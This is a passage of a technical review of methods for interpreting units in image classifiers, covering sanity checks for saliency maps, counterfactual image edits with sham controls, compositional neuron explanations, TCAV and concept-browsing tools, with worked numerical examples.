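Some saliency maps look convincing even though they depend little on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they reset the weights of trained classifiers to random values, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Maps that reflect what a network has learned should differ greatly in both comparisons.

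Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, because the maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients had mixed results. This method averages the gradient over a series of images from a blank one to the original, then multiplies the result by the pixel values. The outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomized, but the signs of the pixel scores were scrambled almost immediately.

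Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. A crisp outline of the dog's ear might therefore come from the photograph and not from the unit. They add that in a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient acts much like an edge detector.

A more direct worry for hidden units is that a map may do little to distinguish one unit from another. Mahendran and Vedaldi asked whether maps from a related family of methods are useful for visualizing neurons, and called their answer "partially negative". Adebayo and colleagues summarize the problem as a lack of neuron discriminativity. Such a map may highlight the main object in a photograph whichever unit the user asks about.

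Several replies accept that a map should depend on the network but dispute what the tests establish. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. If a photograph contains one centred object, a random network's map and the correct map may both land on it, and so look alike even if the method is sound. They trained a classifier on pairs of pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one picture determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, marking the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one. They saw no reason from these tests to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation.

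Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation beat plain gradients when they blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured the effect on the prediction. They give two reasons why the tests disagree:

- Noise scores well. The usual measure of similarity between two maps includes their covariance, which is about zero for independent noise, so a meaningless map can get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them to pass.
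- Randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake matter, and a faithful map should leave it blank both times.

They also report Sundararajan and Taly's finding that integrated gradients passes the randomization check if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. They advise treating the check as pass/fail and not ranking the methods that pass.

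This seems right, and it limits what the randomization test can show. A method that fails deserves suspicion, but the task or the measure may be the cause, and passing shows only that a method meets a minimal requirement. For a hidden unit, the randomization has to start at the unit's own layer, because the layers above it play no part in its activation. The dispute matters little for the enlarged activation map, which depends on the weights by construction. The doubt about that map is whether the activation belongs to the place where it appears.

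### Reliability in 2026

Researchers still use the randomization test, and its result still depends on the similarity measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) deliberately leaves out the measure that Binder and colleagues criticized. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied three measures to a method named SplitLRP after randomizing the last three layers of a classifier. The old and new maps had a similarity of 0.99 or higher on two measures but only 0.45 to 0.56 on the third. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the built-in map of a medical image classifier kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomization, which suggests failure, but the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The maps were so smooth that their cosine similarity stayed high even when they ranked different patches highest.

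Results for one network may not carry over to another. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs, and ranked the methods by how often the highest point of the map fell within a box around the labelled object. The average correlation between the rankings on two networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM's highest point fell in the box 98 percent of the time on ResNet-50 but 55 percent on one of the newer transformers, which is worse than a random point. They also measured how much of a map's total weight fell inside the object's exact outline, and no method got above 60 percent on any network.

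A saliency map that highlights the object may still be wrong, because a classifier may really use the background. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), the maps changed when the weights were randomized, but most gradient-based maps changed only slightly when the pixels were shuffled. These studies test explanations of class outputs, so the best method in one of them may not be the best for a hidden channel. It is safer to use two methods that work differently and to treat any region marked by only one of them as a guess.

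### Do heatmaps improve descriptions?

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) offers some early evidence that heatmaps help an AI system describe a unit. In a model that answers questions about images, the researchers studied sparse-autoencoder features that respond to spatial relations such as "above" or "beside". For each feature, they gave a language model up to five top-activating samples, each an image with text, and asked for a one-sentence description. In a second version, they also laid heatmaps over the images. They then had a model judge which of a new set of samples matched each description, and scored the description with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. In early results, the heatmaps typically raised F1 by about 0.2.

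That is a large gain, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The heatmaps show where the attention heads that contribute most to the feature are looking. They are not saliency maps of the feature itself.
- The model that judged the samples saw heatmaps too. Some of the gain may come from easier judging and not from better descriptions.
- The negative samples were random, so a vague description could do well. "Spatial relations" might pass for a feature that responds only to "above".
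- The result is one sentence in an appendix, with no table or margin of error.

A fairer test would write the descriptions with and without heatmaps, and then judge both sets on the same plain images, including near misses.

### What to ask after seeing a map

For the channel that seems to respond to the dog's ear, the map should lead to at least four further questions.

1. Do the maps of the other top images mark the same kind of thing? If they mark ears in some and wheels in others, the user should investigate two concepts separately.
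2. Does another unit in the same layer get the same map on this photograph? If several unrelated units do, the map reflects the photograph more than the unit.
3. What happens if the user covers the ear, and what if they cover everything else? *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists these two tests, for a model's predictions, under the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If the activation falls from 9 to 2 without the ear but reaches only 4 with the ear alone, the ear matters and so does something around it.
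4. Which property of the ear matters? The user could dye it green, round off its tip, or put a dark wall behind it in place of the sky. Each edit changes one candidate concept and leaves the others mostly alone.

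## How do counterfactual images test a suspected concept?

A counterfactual image is a copy of an image with one property changed. To test whether the channel that marked the dog's ear responds to its triangular shape, the user rounds off the tip and changes nothing else. If the activation falls from 9 to 3, the shape matters. If it stays at 9, "triangle" is probably wrong, at least for this photograph.

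Two versions of one photograph make a better comparison than two photographs. A dog with pointed ears and a dog with floppy ears usually also differ in breed, pose and background, and any of these could explain a difference in activation. For $n$ originals $x_i$ and their edited versions $x_i'$, the result of the test is the average change:

$$
\bar\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(x_i')-a(x_i)\big]
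$$

An edit can change the activation even if the concept is irrelevant, so the user also needs a sham edit. This is a change of about the same size, made with the same tool, that keeps the concept. For example, if the user tests "striped fur" by giving three animals plain coats, the sham edit repaints each original coat but keeps the stripes.

| Photograph | Original | Plain coat | Sham edit |
|---|---|---|---|
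| Tiger | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Zebra | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Tabby cat | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Removing the stripes lowers the activation by 4 on average and the sham edit lowers it by 1, so the stripes account for a drop of about 3. But the cat's activation falls by 1 after either edit, so something about the cat other than its stripes seems to activate the channel.

### Removing and adding a concept

To test whether a concept is necessary, the user removes it from images that activate the unit, for instance by replacing a striped coat with a plain one, and checks whether the activation falls. To test whether the concept is sufficient, the user adds it to an unrelated image, for instance by covering a sofa in striped fur, and checks whether the activation rises.

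Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, ran necessity tests on units in ResNet-50 that their system had already labelled. They took photographs that activated each unit and used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object. Removing the volcano brought the activation of the "volcano" unit close to zero, and removing the steam train did the same for the "steam train" unit. Both units clearly depend on something that disappeared in the edit. But removing a volcano usually also removes a mountain and a column of smoke, so the labels "mountain" and "smoke" would have passed the same test.

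The verification step in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, which rejected "small round beards" for one neuron, is closer to a test of sufficiency. It generates new images from a description and measures how often they activate the unit. For ResNet-50, images generated from CLIP-Dissect's descriptions activated the unit 58 percent of the time on average, compared with 45 percent for Network Dissection and 86 percent for the paper's own method. That method discards concepts that fail this test, so the comparison favours it. There is also no unedited version of each image to compare it with. A generated tiger may appear in a jungle, and the user can't tell whether the tiger or the jungle activated the unit.

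A description can pass both tests and still be wrong. Suppose the channel responds to striped fur on any animal:

- "Animal" is too broad. It passes the necessity test, because removing the tiger removes its stripes. It fails the sufficiency test as long as the user adds a variety of animals, such as elephants and frogs.
- "Tiger" is too narrow, but it passes both tests. Removing a tiger lowers the activation and adding one raises it. To find the mistake, the user has to keep the tiger and change only its coat, or notice that zebras also activate the channel.

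A concept can fail the necessity test and still be correct. If the user removes one zebra from a photograph, for example, a second zebra may keep the unit active. The user has to remove every instance of the concept, and any other feature that could activate the unit by itself.

### When adding something lowers the activation

Some units respond partly to what is missing from an image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. To look for such units, they pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each of the 100 images that most activated each channel in a network's last layer. In VGG19, an older image classifier, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch. Random patches lowered it to 2.68, and the patches that activated the channel least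 lowered it to 0.94, while those that activated it most raised it to 3.88.

The random patches serve as a sham edit here, since their borders are similarly abrupt. They account for only a small part of the drop, so the chosen patches do suppress the channels. Hesse and colleagues found that channels important for one class were often suppressed by features of similar classes. One channel responded to Border Collies and was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Its top-activating images would suggest "Border Collie" but would not show the suppression.

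An edit that swaps one thing for another is hard to interpret. If the user replaces a collie's snout with a Leonberger's, the activation may fall because the collie's snout is gone, because the Leonberger's has appeared, or for both reasons. The user can distinguish these effects with two edits, one that hides the collie's snout and one that adds a Leonberger elsewhere in the picture. It also helps to read the unit's value before the network sets negative values to zero, because afterward a unit that is suppressed by the added content and one that doesn't respond to it may both show 0.

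The same problem can affect a class output. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it, then used a standard correction to stop the classifier from relying on the patch. The corrected classifier recognised 88 percent of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 17 percent once a patch was added. It had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy.

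### How to make the images

Some edits need no generative model. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes a method that changes the hue, texture, shape, contrast or saturation of an image to see which of them matters to a classifier. A user who suspects that a unit responds to orange could test this by changing only the hue.

Masking a region leaves a flat patch, as in occlusion. Inpainting fills the region with plausible content based on the surroundings, and may add a new object. Both can remove an ear, but neither works well for changing a property of the ear, such as its pointed tip. Pasting in a region from another image can add a concept, but the result usually has a visible border and the wrong lighting.

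A generative model can make subtler changes. The earlier kind, *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes, edits images in a compressed latent space. A generator $g$ turns a list of numbers $v$, called a latent code, into an image $g(v)$. To edit a photograph, the system first searches for a code whose image closely matches it, then changes the code:

$$
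v=\arg\min_{u}\,\lVert g(u)-x\rVert^2,\qquad x'=g(v+\delta)
$$

Ideally, a direction $\delta$ would change only the stripes, but it often changes several things at once. The image $g(v)$ also never matches the photograph exactly.

Diffusion models are now the standard choice. The system adds noise to the photograph until some of its detail is gone, then removes the noise step by step while guiding the result towards a target $y$, such as "a tiger with a plain coat". Each step follows the direction

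$$
\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)
$$

where the first term favours realistic images and the second favours images that match the target. The amount of noise is a compromise. With too little the stripes survive, and with too much the tiger may come back in a different pose.

Text guidance is convenient because the user can type the suspected concept, but it works less well for concepts that are hard to depict. When Zaigrajew and colleagues generated images for abstract phrases such as "weighted axis", differences in lighting and camera angle often obscured the concept. A low activation for such a phrase may therefore result from how the generator depicted it.

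### The smallest change that switches a unit off

For a minimal edit, the user doesn't choose the property to change. The system searches for the edited image closest to the original that brings the activation below some threshold $\theta$:

$$
\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad a(x')\le\theta
$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between the images. If a photograph of a tiger activates the channel at 9 and $\theta$ is 1, the ideal result would be the same tiger with just enough of its stripes removed.

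Searching over pixels rarely gives this result. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) explain in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that gradient-based methods tend to find adversarial examples, where pixel changes too small to see have a large effect on the output. The tiger would look the same but the channel would no longer activate, so the user would learn nothing about stripes. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore search over a generative model's representation of the image, which keeps the edits closer to changes that people can see.

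Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, applied this idea to hidden units and called the results neuron counterfactuals. Their system finds the starting noise and text encoding from which Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reproduces a real photograph. It then adjusts them to raise or lower one unit's activation without changing the main object much. In simplified form, it maximizes

$$
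\pm\,a(x')-w\,\lVert S\odot(x'-x)\rVert^2
$$

where $S$ is 1 on the object and 0 on the background, and $w$ sets the penalty for changing the object. The plus sign raises the activation and the minus sign lowers it.

One test used counterfactual images on units that earlier researchers had marked as responding to the background. For a unit linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation enhanced the sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. A unit linked to "prairie chicken" had the same effect on dry grass. The classifier's confidence in the class changed greatly, although the animal hardly changed.

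These images are easy to read, but they don't test a concept the user already had in mind. The user still has to name what changed, so "sand" becomes another candidate to test with a separate edit. The penalty also keeps the crab nearly fixed, so the method would probably miss a unit's response to the crab itself.

Much research on counterfactual images still concerns class outputs. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) use a saliency-style explanation to choose which region of an image to change, then edit that region until the classifier switches to another class. A saliency map of a hidden unit could restrict an edit in the same way, but the edit would aim to change the unit's activation instead of the predicted class.

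### Testing guesses on faces and flowers

*Explainability Requires Interactivity* (Kirchler, Graf and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that lets users make such edits themselves. A user guesses which feature a classifier is sensitive to, edits an image to change that feature, and sees whether the classifier's score changes as expected. The tool uses StyleGAN2, a generator that builds an image in layers, each controlled by a "style". To edit an image, the user blends styles from a reference image into some of its layers. The researchers got the best results from reference images that resembled the original in everything except the feature being tested.

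They tried it on a classifier trained to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities. Four kinds of heat map mostly marked the mouth, which is what most people would expect. The edits told a more complicated story:

- Closing an open mouth barely lowered the score in two photographs, though adding a slight smile to another face switched the output to "smiling".
- Darker skin and hair moved one face from an uncertain score to a confident "not smiling". A different face kept its confident "smiling" with darker skin.
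- Moderate makeup moved the uncertain face to a confident "smiling" with no noticeable change in expression. On another face, makeup had the opposite effect.

The heat maps may have been right about the mouth, but they did not show that skin colour or makeup mattered. The mixed results also show why a user should repeat an edit on many images. Someone who tried makeup only on the first face would have concluded that it always makes the classifier more likely to predict a smile.

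A second classifier distinguished sunflowers from black-eyed Susans, which are yellow flowers with a dark centre. Changing the shade of the petals made little difference, but making the centre darker and slightly smaller switched the output from "sunflower" to "black-eyed Susan". Further edits showed that the size of the centre alone didn't determine the output, since a large centre didn't always produce "black-eyed Susan" and a small one didn't always produce "sunflower".

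The researchers selected these case studies themselves, and theцases concern class outputs. They show that editing can reveal things a heat map misses, but not that an average user would find them. Kirchler and colleagues also concede that confirmation bias may persist, since a user can test a guess but may still misread the result.

### Can people predict the result?

People wouldn't need to run an edit if they could predict its effect from a unit's top-activating images. Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people can do this in the 2021 experiment on covered photographs. They took photographs that strongly activated a channel in Inception V1 and made two copies of each, covering a different 90-by-90-pixel square in each copy. One square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation,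 so random guesses would be right 50 percent of the time.

Each participant worked under one of five conditions:

- nine feature visualizations of the channel;
- nine strongly activating photographs;
- a mix of five photographs and four feature visualizations;
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except in the region that mattered most;
- no reference images.

Fifty people recruited online took part in each condition. They were right 60 ± 3 percent of the time without references, 67 ± 4 percent with feature visualizations, and between 66 and 67 percent in the other three conditions. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the rest. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 percent better, so carelessness or lack of expertise can't explain much of the result.

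Simple rules that used no information about the channel achieved much of this accuracy. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63 percent, as did always choosing the copy in which the square hid the plainer patch. The references therefore raised accuracy only about four points above either rule.

Feature visualizations are meant to isolate what causes a unit to activate. If they did, they should have had a clear advantage here, but they had none. The blurred photographs also didn't help more than plain photographs, even though they showed people exactly which region mattered in each reference image.

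The task is limited because a square often covers several features at once. People also did better when the two copies differed more in activation, so some of the errors come from pairs with similar activations. Accuracy varied by unit, with a few easy ones and many near chance. Even so, the earlier experiment by Borowski and colleagues found 92 percent accuracy when people chose between two different photographs. Recognising what a unit responds to seems much easier than predicting what an edit will do, so running the edit is safer than imagining its result.

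### How an edit can mislead

An edit may change too much or too little. When Kirchler and colleagues darkened the skin of one face, its eyes also became somewhat larger, which might have affected the smile score. When they changed faces automatically along a learned "makeup" direction, face shape and expression changed too. In the removal tests by Zaigrajew and colleagues, the editing model sometimes left part of the object behind or altered something unrelated. The user should therefore check every edited image, ideally beside a map of the changed pixels, and discard failed edits before seeing the activations. Otherwise the user may be tempted to call an edit a failure only when its result is inconvenient.

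Making the same change in several ways also helps. If the activation falls whether the user removes the stripes by inpainting, with a latent code or with a text prompt, an accidental change to the image is less likely to be the cause, because the three methods tend to make different mistakes. For images made from scratch, the user can switch generators. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared three generators on 100 units. Activations did not differ significantly between SDXL and FLUX, but the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave lower activations than SDXL. Low activation on images from one generator is therefore weak evidence against a concept.

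Artifacts can change the activation even if the edit looks perfect. In the removal tests, the editing model sometimes returned an image with a different resolution, which could lower the activation by itself. Such errors are especially misleading in a necessity test, because the original is one of the images that activate the unit most. Almost any disturbance is likely to lower its activation, so a bad edit can appear to confirm the hypothesis. A sufficiency test that starts from an unrelated image is less vulnerable, because random damage rarely activates a selective unit strongly.

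Besides the sham edit, the user can send the photograph through the editing tool without asking for any change. Suppose the unit's activation is 9 for the original tiger, 6 for the tool's copy, and 5 for the tiger edited to have a plain coat. Only 1 of the total drop of 4 can be due to removing the stripes, because passing the photograph through the tool already lowered the activation by 3.

Finally, the edited image may be unlike anything in the training data. This was a problem with the black patches on breast scans, and it also affects a flawlessly edited picture of a tiger without stripes, since the network has probably never seen one. The activation might then fall because the animal is strange rather than because its stripes are missing. To check, the user can test an equally strange tiger that keeps its stripes, such as one with blue stripes. If the activation stays at 8 with blue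 stripes but falls to 3 with a plain coat, strangeness is probably not the reason. The user can also avoid the problem by choosing an animal that occurs both with and without stripes, such as a cat, and comparing the edited image with real photographs of cats with plain coats.

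## How does a user narrow a rough guess to a precise concept?

An edit can show that a guess is wrong, but the user still has to come up with a better one. Suppose the guess for a channel is "dog", because its top images show dogs and removing the dog lowers the activation. Many other dogs barely activate it, so the guess is too rough. The user can revise it in four ways:

- split the concept, by sorting photographs of dogs by breed, pose or coat and comparing the activations;
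- widen it, by trying wolves, sheep and teddy bears;
- combine it with other concepts, using AND, OR and NOT;
- introduce a new term by collecting images that show it, which helps when there is no convenient word.

It's easiest to interpret a split on one or two properties at a time. Say that four groups of dogs have these average activations:

| | Curly coat | Smooth coat |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 8 | 3 |
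| Lying down | 8 | 2 |

The coat makes a difference of 5 or 6 and the pose makes almost none, so the user moves on to "dog with a curly coat". The user then widens this guess and finds that a sheep also gives 8, while a curly wig gives only 2. The best guess is now "curly fur on an animal". It requires curly fur but includes animals other than dogs, so the user could not have reached it just by splitting "dog".

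A split can also mislead. If most of the curly dogs are poodles, the user can't tell from the table whether the unit responds to coat or breed, and should compare curly and clipped poodles. Someone who tries twenty irrelevant properties should expect about one to pass a 5 percent significance test by chance, so the chosen split needs a second test on new photographs.

### Searching for logical combinations

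Trying combinations by hand soon becomes tedious. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, wrote a program that searches for them. Like Network Dissection, it needs images in which people have labelled the pixels with concepts. It turns the unit's activation map into a mask that marks the strongest 0.5 percent of positions across the whole dataset. A logical formula also yields a mask: AND keeps the pixels that carry both labels, OR keeps those that carry either, and NOT keeps those without the label. The program scores formula $L$ for unit $n$ by intersection over union (IoU):

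$$
\mathrm{IoU}(n,L)=\frac{\sum_x \mathbb{1}\big[M_n(x)\wedge L(x)\big]}{\sum_x \mathbb{1}\big[M_n(x)\vee L(x)\big]}
$$

Here $M_n(x)$ is 1 where the unit is strongly active and $L(x)$ is 1 where the formula holds. A score of 1 means the two masks coincide.

For one unit, the program found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". An example with invented numbers shows how the last term can help. Suppose the unit's mask covers 100 pixels, and "water OR river" covers 300, of which 60 lie inside the mask. The IoU is 60/340, or 0.18. Excluding blue water removes 200 of the 300 pixels but only 5 of the 60 inside the mask, so the IoU rises to 55/145, or 0.38.

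The dataset had 1,105 concepts, and there are about 12 billion ways to chain three of them with AND, OR and AND NOT. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) calls an exhaustive search infeasible in most of the usual settings. Mu and Andreas instead used a beam search, which extends each of the ten best formulas with every concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. Each step requires scoring about 33,000 formulas. The search can miss a good combination if neither part scores well alone.

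The search covered 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 image network trained to recognise places. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For unit 106, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts reached 0.12, and one of ten reached 0.17 by adding pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields and excluding football fields and railings. The unit apparently detects sports fields in general, except for football fields, so the label "bullring" was far too narrow.

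Even 0.17 looks low, partly because the threshold limits the unit's mask to 0.5 percent of all pixels. A concept that covers 3 percent of pixels can't score above 0.17 even if it contains the whole mask. A low score also makes it easier for weak terms to enter a formula. Adding a concept with OR raises the IoU whenever the ratio of its new pixels inside the mask to those outside is higher than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.06, a new term can improve the score even if 94 percent of its new pixels are outside the mask. Such a term still matches the mask much better than chance, but the later terms of a long formula are more like suggestions for further tests than parts of a concept.

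A user can also use a formula to predict how editing an image will change a network's output. The unit for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a photograph blue, several networks switched their output to "grotto". Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed ResNet-18's output to "clean room", as expected from its formulas, but the other networks did not make this error. These are a few hand-picked cases, but they test the effect of an edit, while the IoU measures only overlap. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as causal proof.

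*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extends the earlier search by scoring formulas over a chosen range of activations, so that a unit can have one formula for strong activations and another for moderate ones. To save time, it also uses a quick estimate of each formula's score to skip candidates that score too low to keep, and proves that this never discards the best formula within the beam. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) includes a similar beam search, which stops computing exact scores once the remaining estimates fall below the score of the worst formula it has kept. These faster searches still need labelled pixels, which *CoSy* (2024) lists as a requirement of the original method.

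### Letting people form their own groups

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, asked five people to sort image regions into groups that made sense to them and to name the groups, instead of using a fixed list of concepts.

The regions came from a classifier of bird species. Its layer of 4,096 features was too large to inspect, so for each of 12 species the researchers trained a small extra network that reproduced the species' score from five features. For each photograph, they kept the smallest set of features that supplied at least 90 percent of the positive part of the score. For example, if the positive contributions were 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, they would keep the first two. This left between one and three features per photograph on average, depending on the species, and a saliency method marked the image region behind each one.

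Annotators saw all the regions for a species together, without knowing which feature had produced which region. They could create and merge groups, move regions between them, and leave regions out. The instructions ruled out concepts that applied to only one or two images.

For most species, annotators left roughly 20 to 40 percent of the regions unnamed. Many of these looked like noise, such as a highlight on the edge of the photograph or on an unclear patch of background. Others made sense but had too few similar regions to form a group. The annotators largely agreed on which regions to name. Most often all five named a region, and the next most common outcome was that none did. For most annotators, fewer than half of the photographs had a name for every important region, though the great majority had at least one.

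The researchers compared two people's groups by pairing each group from one person with at most one group from the other. On average, 78 percent of the regions that both people had named fell into matching groups. The figure rose to 91 percent when one group could match several, so part of the disagreement was about how finely to divide the birds.

Agreement on the words was weaker. Matched groups had equivalent names, such as "beak" and "nose", only 57 percent of the time (weighted by the number of shared regions), and only 30 percent of the time for one species. The figure was 98 percent if one name only had to include the other, but even "wing" and "wing and eye" would pass this lenient test. A user who records a concept should therefore save the example images along with the name.

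The study also shows that a network's features can match people's concepts only loosely. The most common concept for a feature covered only about half of the regions people had named for it. This was partly because there were more concepts than features, but a user questioning one of these features would still often have found several bird parts.

All the photographs showed birds, which have a few obvious parts with familiar names, so agreement might be lower for less familiar material. The researchers also didn't test whether the groups could predict a feature's response to new photographs. *User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the work, uses such groups to count how often a network relies on each combination of concepts. Its user study covered two recognition tasks and again found significant agreement between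 participants.

### Defining a concept with example images

A user who already has a concept in mind can define it with images instead of words. The best-known method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues developed for class outputs. To find out whether curly fur matters to the class "poodle", it works as follows:

1. The user collects photographs of curly fur and a second set without it.
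2. The system runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one layer, so that each photograph becomes a vector.
3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector $v$ that is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the curly examples is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph $x$ of a poodle, it computes how the class score $s$ would change if the layer's activations $z$ moved slightly in the direction $v$.

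The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs $X$ for which this change is positive:

$$
\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X:\ \nabla_z s(x)\cdot v>0\}\big|}{|X|}
$$

A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards curly fur would raise the "poodle" score for 90 percent of the photographs. It doesn't measure the size of the increase, so tiny effects can produce a high score. A meaningless set of examples can produce a vector too, so the system repeats the procedure with different counterexamples and checks whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

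To test a hidden unit, the user can replace $s$ with the unit's activation and take $z$ from an earlier layer. The unit's own layer won't work for an ordinary neuron because the gradient there is 1 for the neuron itself and 0 for its neighbours, so every photograph gives the same result and the score can only be 0 or 1. A simpler check is to run both sets of photographs through the network and compare the unit's activations.

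The choice of counterexamples matters in either case. If the curly animals stand in fields and the counterexamples are teapots in kitchens, the vector may represent grass or animals in general. Smooth-coated animals in fields would be better counterexamples.

Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, object that the user has to find 50 to 150 example images, which becomes impractical for combinations of concepts. Testing "ambulance with a cross but no blue sky", for example, requires a set of photographs that show exactly that. In their system, crowd workers describe the regions that saliency maps highlight, which turns each photograph into a list of concepts. The user can then type a query such as "orange-stripe AND light AND NOT chassis" and see how the combination relates to the classifier's output. Collecting the descriptions takes more work at the start, but each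 new combination then needs only a new query.

### Two tools for asking about concepts

ConceptExplainer lets people browse concepts interactively for classes, and ConceptTracer does so for individual neurons. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is designed to spare users the work of collecting examples. It cuts 50 photographs of each class into segments, sorts the segments into ten groups by how GoogLeNet represents them, and uses TCAV to discard groups without a clear influence. This produced 1,211 concepts for 143 classes.

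A user can ask which concepts influence a class, which classes share a concept, and how a concept affected one photograph. Zebras and lionfish, for instance, share stripes. A tiger-stripe pattern had a negative influence on the class "tiger cat", and a user can find the reason in the photographs, some of which show tigers mislabelled as tiger cats. A couple of participants in the user study discovered the mislabelling without prompting.

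That study had ten participants, nine of them graduate students in computer science and none with expertise in deep learning. They completed three tasks and then explored freely, taking 86 minutes on average. Most rated the system easy to use, but the study didn't compare it with a static explanation, so the ratings don't show whether the interaction helped. Some of the automatic concepts had no visible theme, and participants sometimes got stuck on them. Participants could drill down to a surprising result, but the interface couldn't answer their questions about its cause, such as why the letters "police" counted against the class "police van".

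*ConceptTracer* works from a fixed list of concepts. For every pair of neuron and concept, it computes their normalized mutual information $\hat I$, which measures from 0 to 1 how strongly the neuron's activations $\mathbf a_i$ depend on the concept's labels $\mathbf b_j$. The paper names this value saliency, though it has nothing to do with saliency maps. A second measure, selectivity, is the concept's share of the neuron's total:

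$$
\mathrm{selectivity}(\mathbf a_i,\mathbf b_j)=\frac{\hat I(\mathbf a_i,\mathbf b_j)}{\sum_{c}\hat I(\mathbf a_i,\mathbf b_c)}
$$

Users can look at these measures for the whole network, a layer or a single neuron, or start from a concept and find the neurons that match it. A neuron's selectivity for a concept depends on which other concepts are on the list. If a neuron scores 0.3 for "curly fur", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "grass", its selectivity for curly fur is 0.5. Deleting "dog" from the list raises this to 0.75 without any change to the neuron.

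The paper demonstrates the tool on TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, using records from an emergency department. The concepts were diagnostic codes, which already form a hierarchy that a user can follow from general to specific. For example, "signs and symptoms" contains "shock", which contains "cardiogenic shock". One neuron depended clearly on a code for electrolyte disorders and much less on the neighbouring code for volume depletion, even though the input data combined the two in a single feature. But fewer than 1 percent of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for any concept. The others may respond to mixtures of concepts, or to something that has no diagnostic code. The paper reports no user study.

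### Concepts without a name

Some units detect a clear concept that the vocabulary has no word for. Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. In 28 of those 88, the words in the formula had no obvious connection. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the images showed that the unit detected vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. A longer formula would probably only have listed more things with rails.

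Such a list looks much like the formula of a polysemantic unit, but two kinds of photograph can distinguish them. One shows rails on something outside the formula, such as a farm gate turned on its side. The other shows an object from the formula without rails, such as a bus from behind. If the gate activates the unit and the bus doesn't, "vertical rails" is a good description. If both activate it, the unit may respond to buses as well as rails.

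Some textures and mixtures have no descriptive phrase like "vertical rails". In the bird study, annotators resorted to names such as "multiple parts captured" and "bottom body", which Hamidi-Haines and colleagues found too ambiguous to match. The user can instead define such a concept by example, giving it a provisional name like "texture A" and collecting ten images that show it and ten near misses that don't. If a second person can use these to predict which new photographs activate the unit, the concept is useful even without a proper name. Participants in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues managed a similar task without naming anything.

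It is tempting to settle for the nearest available word instead. "Fur" might pass for texture A until someone tests it on a carpet.

### When one unit has two concepts

Drilling down may also leave the user with two concepts that have nothing in common, such as dogs' faces and bicycle wheels. The user should first check that each activates the unit without the other, because the top images might include dogs in bicycle baskets. The user can then look for a shared property, such as a round outline with a dark centre. If the user finds none, the unit is probably polysemantic. Mu and Andreas judged 31 percent of their sample to be polysemantic from reading the formulas, but they sampled only one layer of one network.

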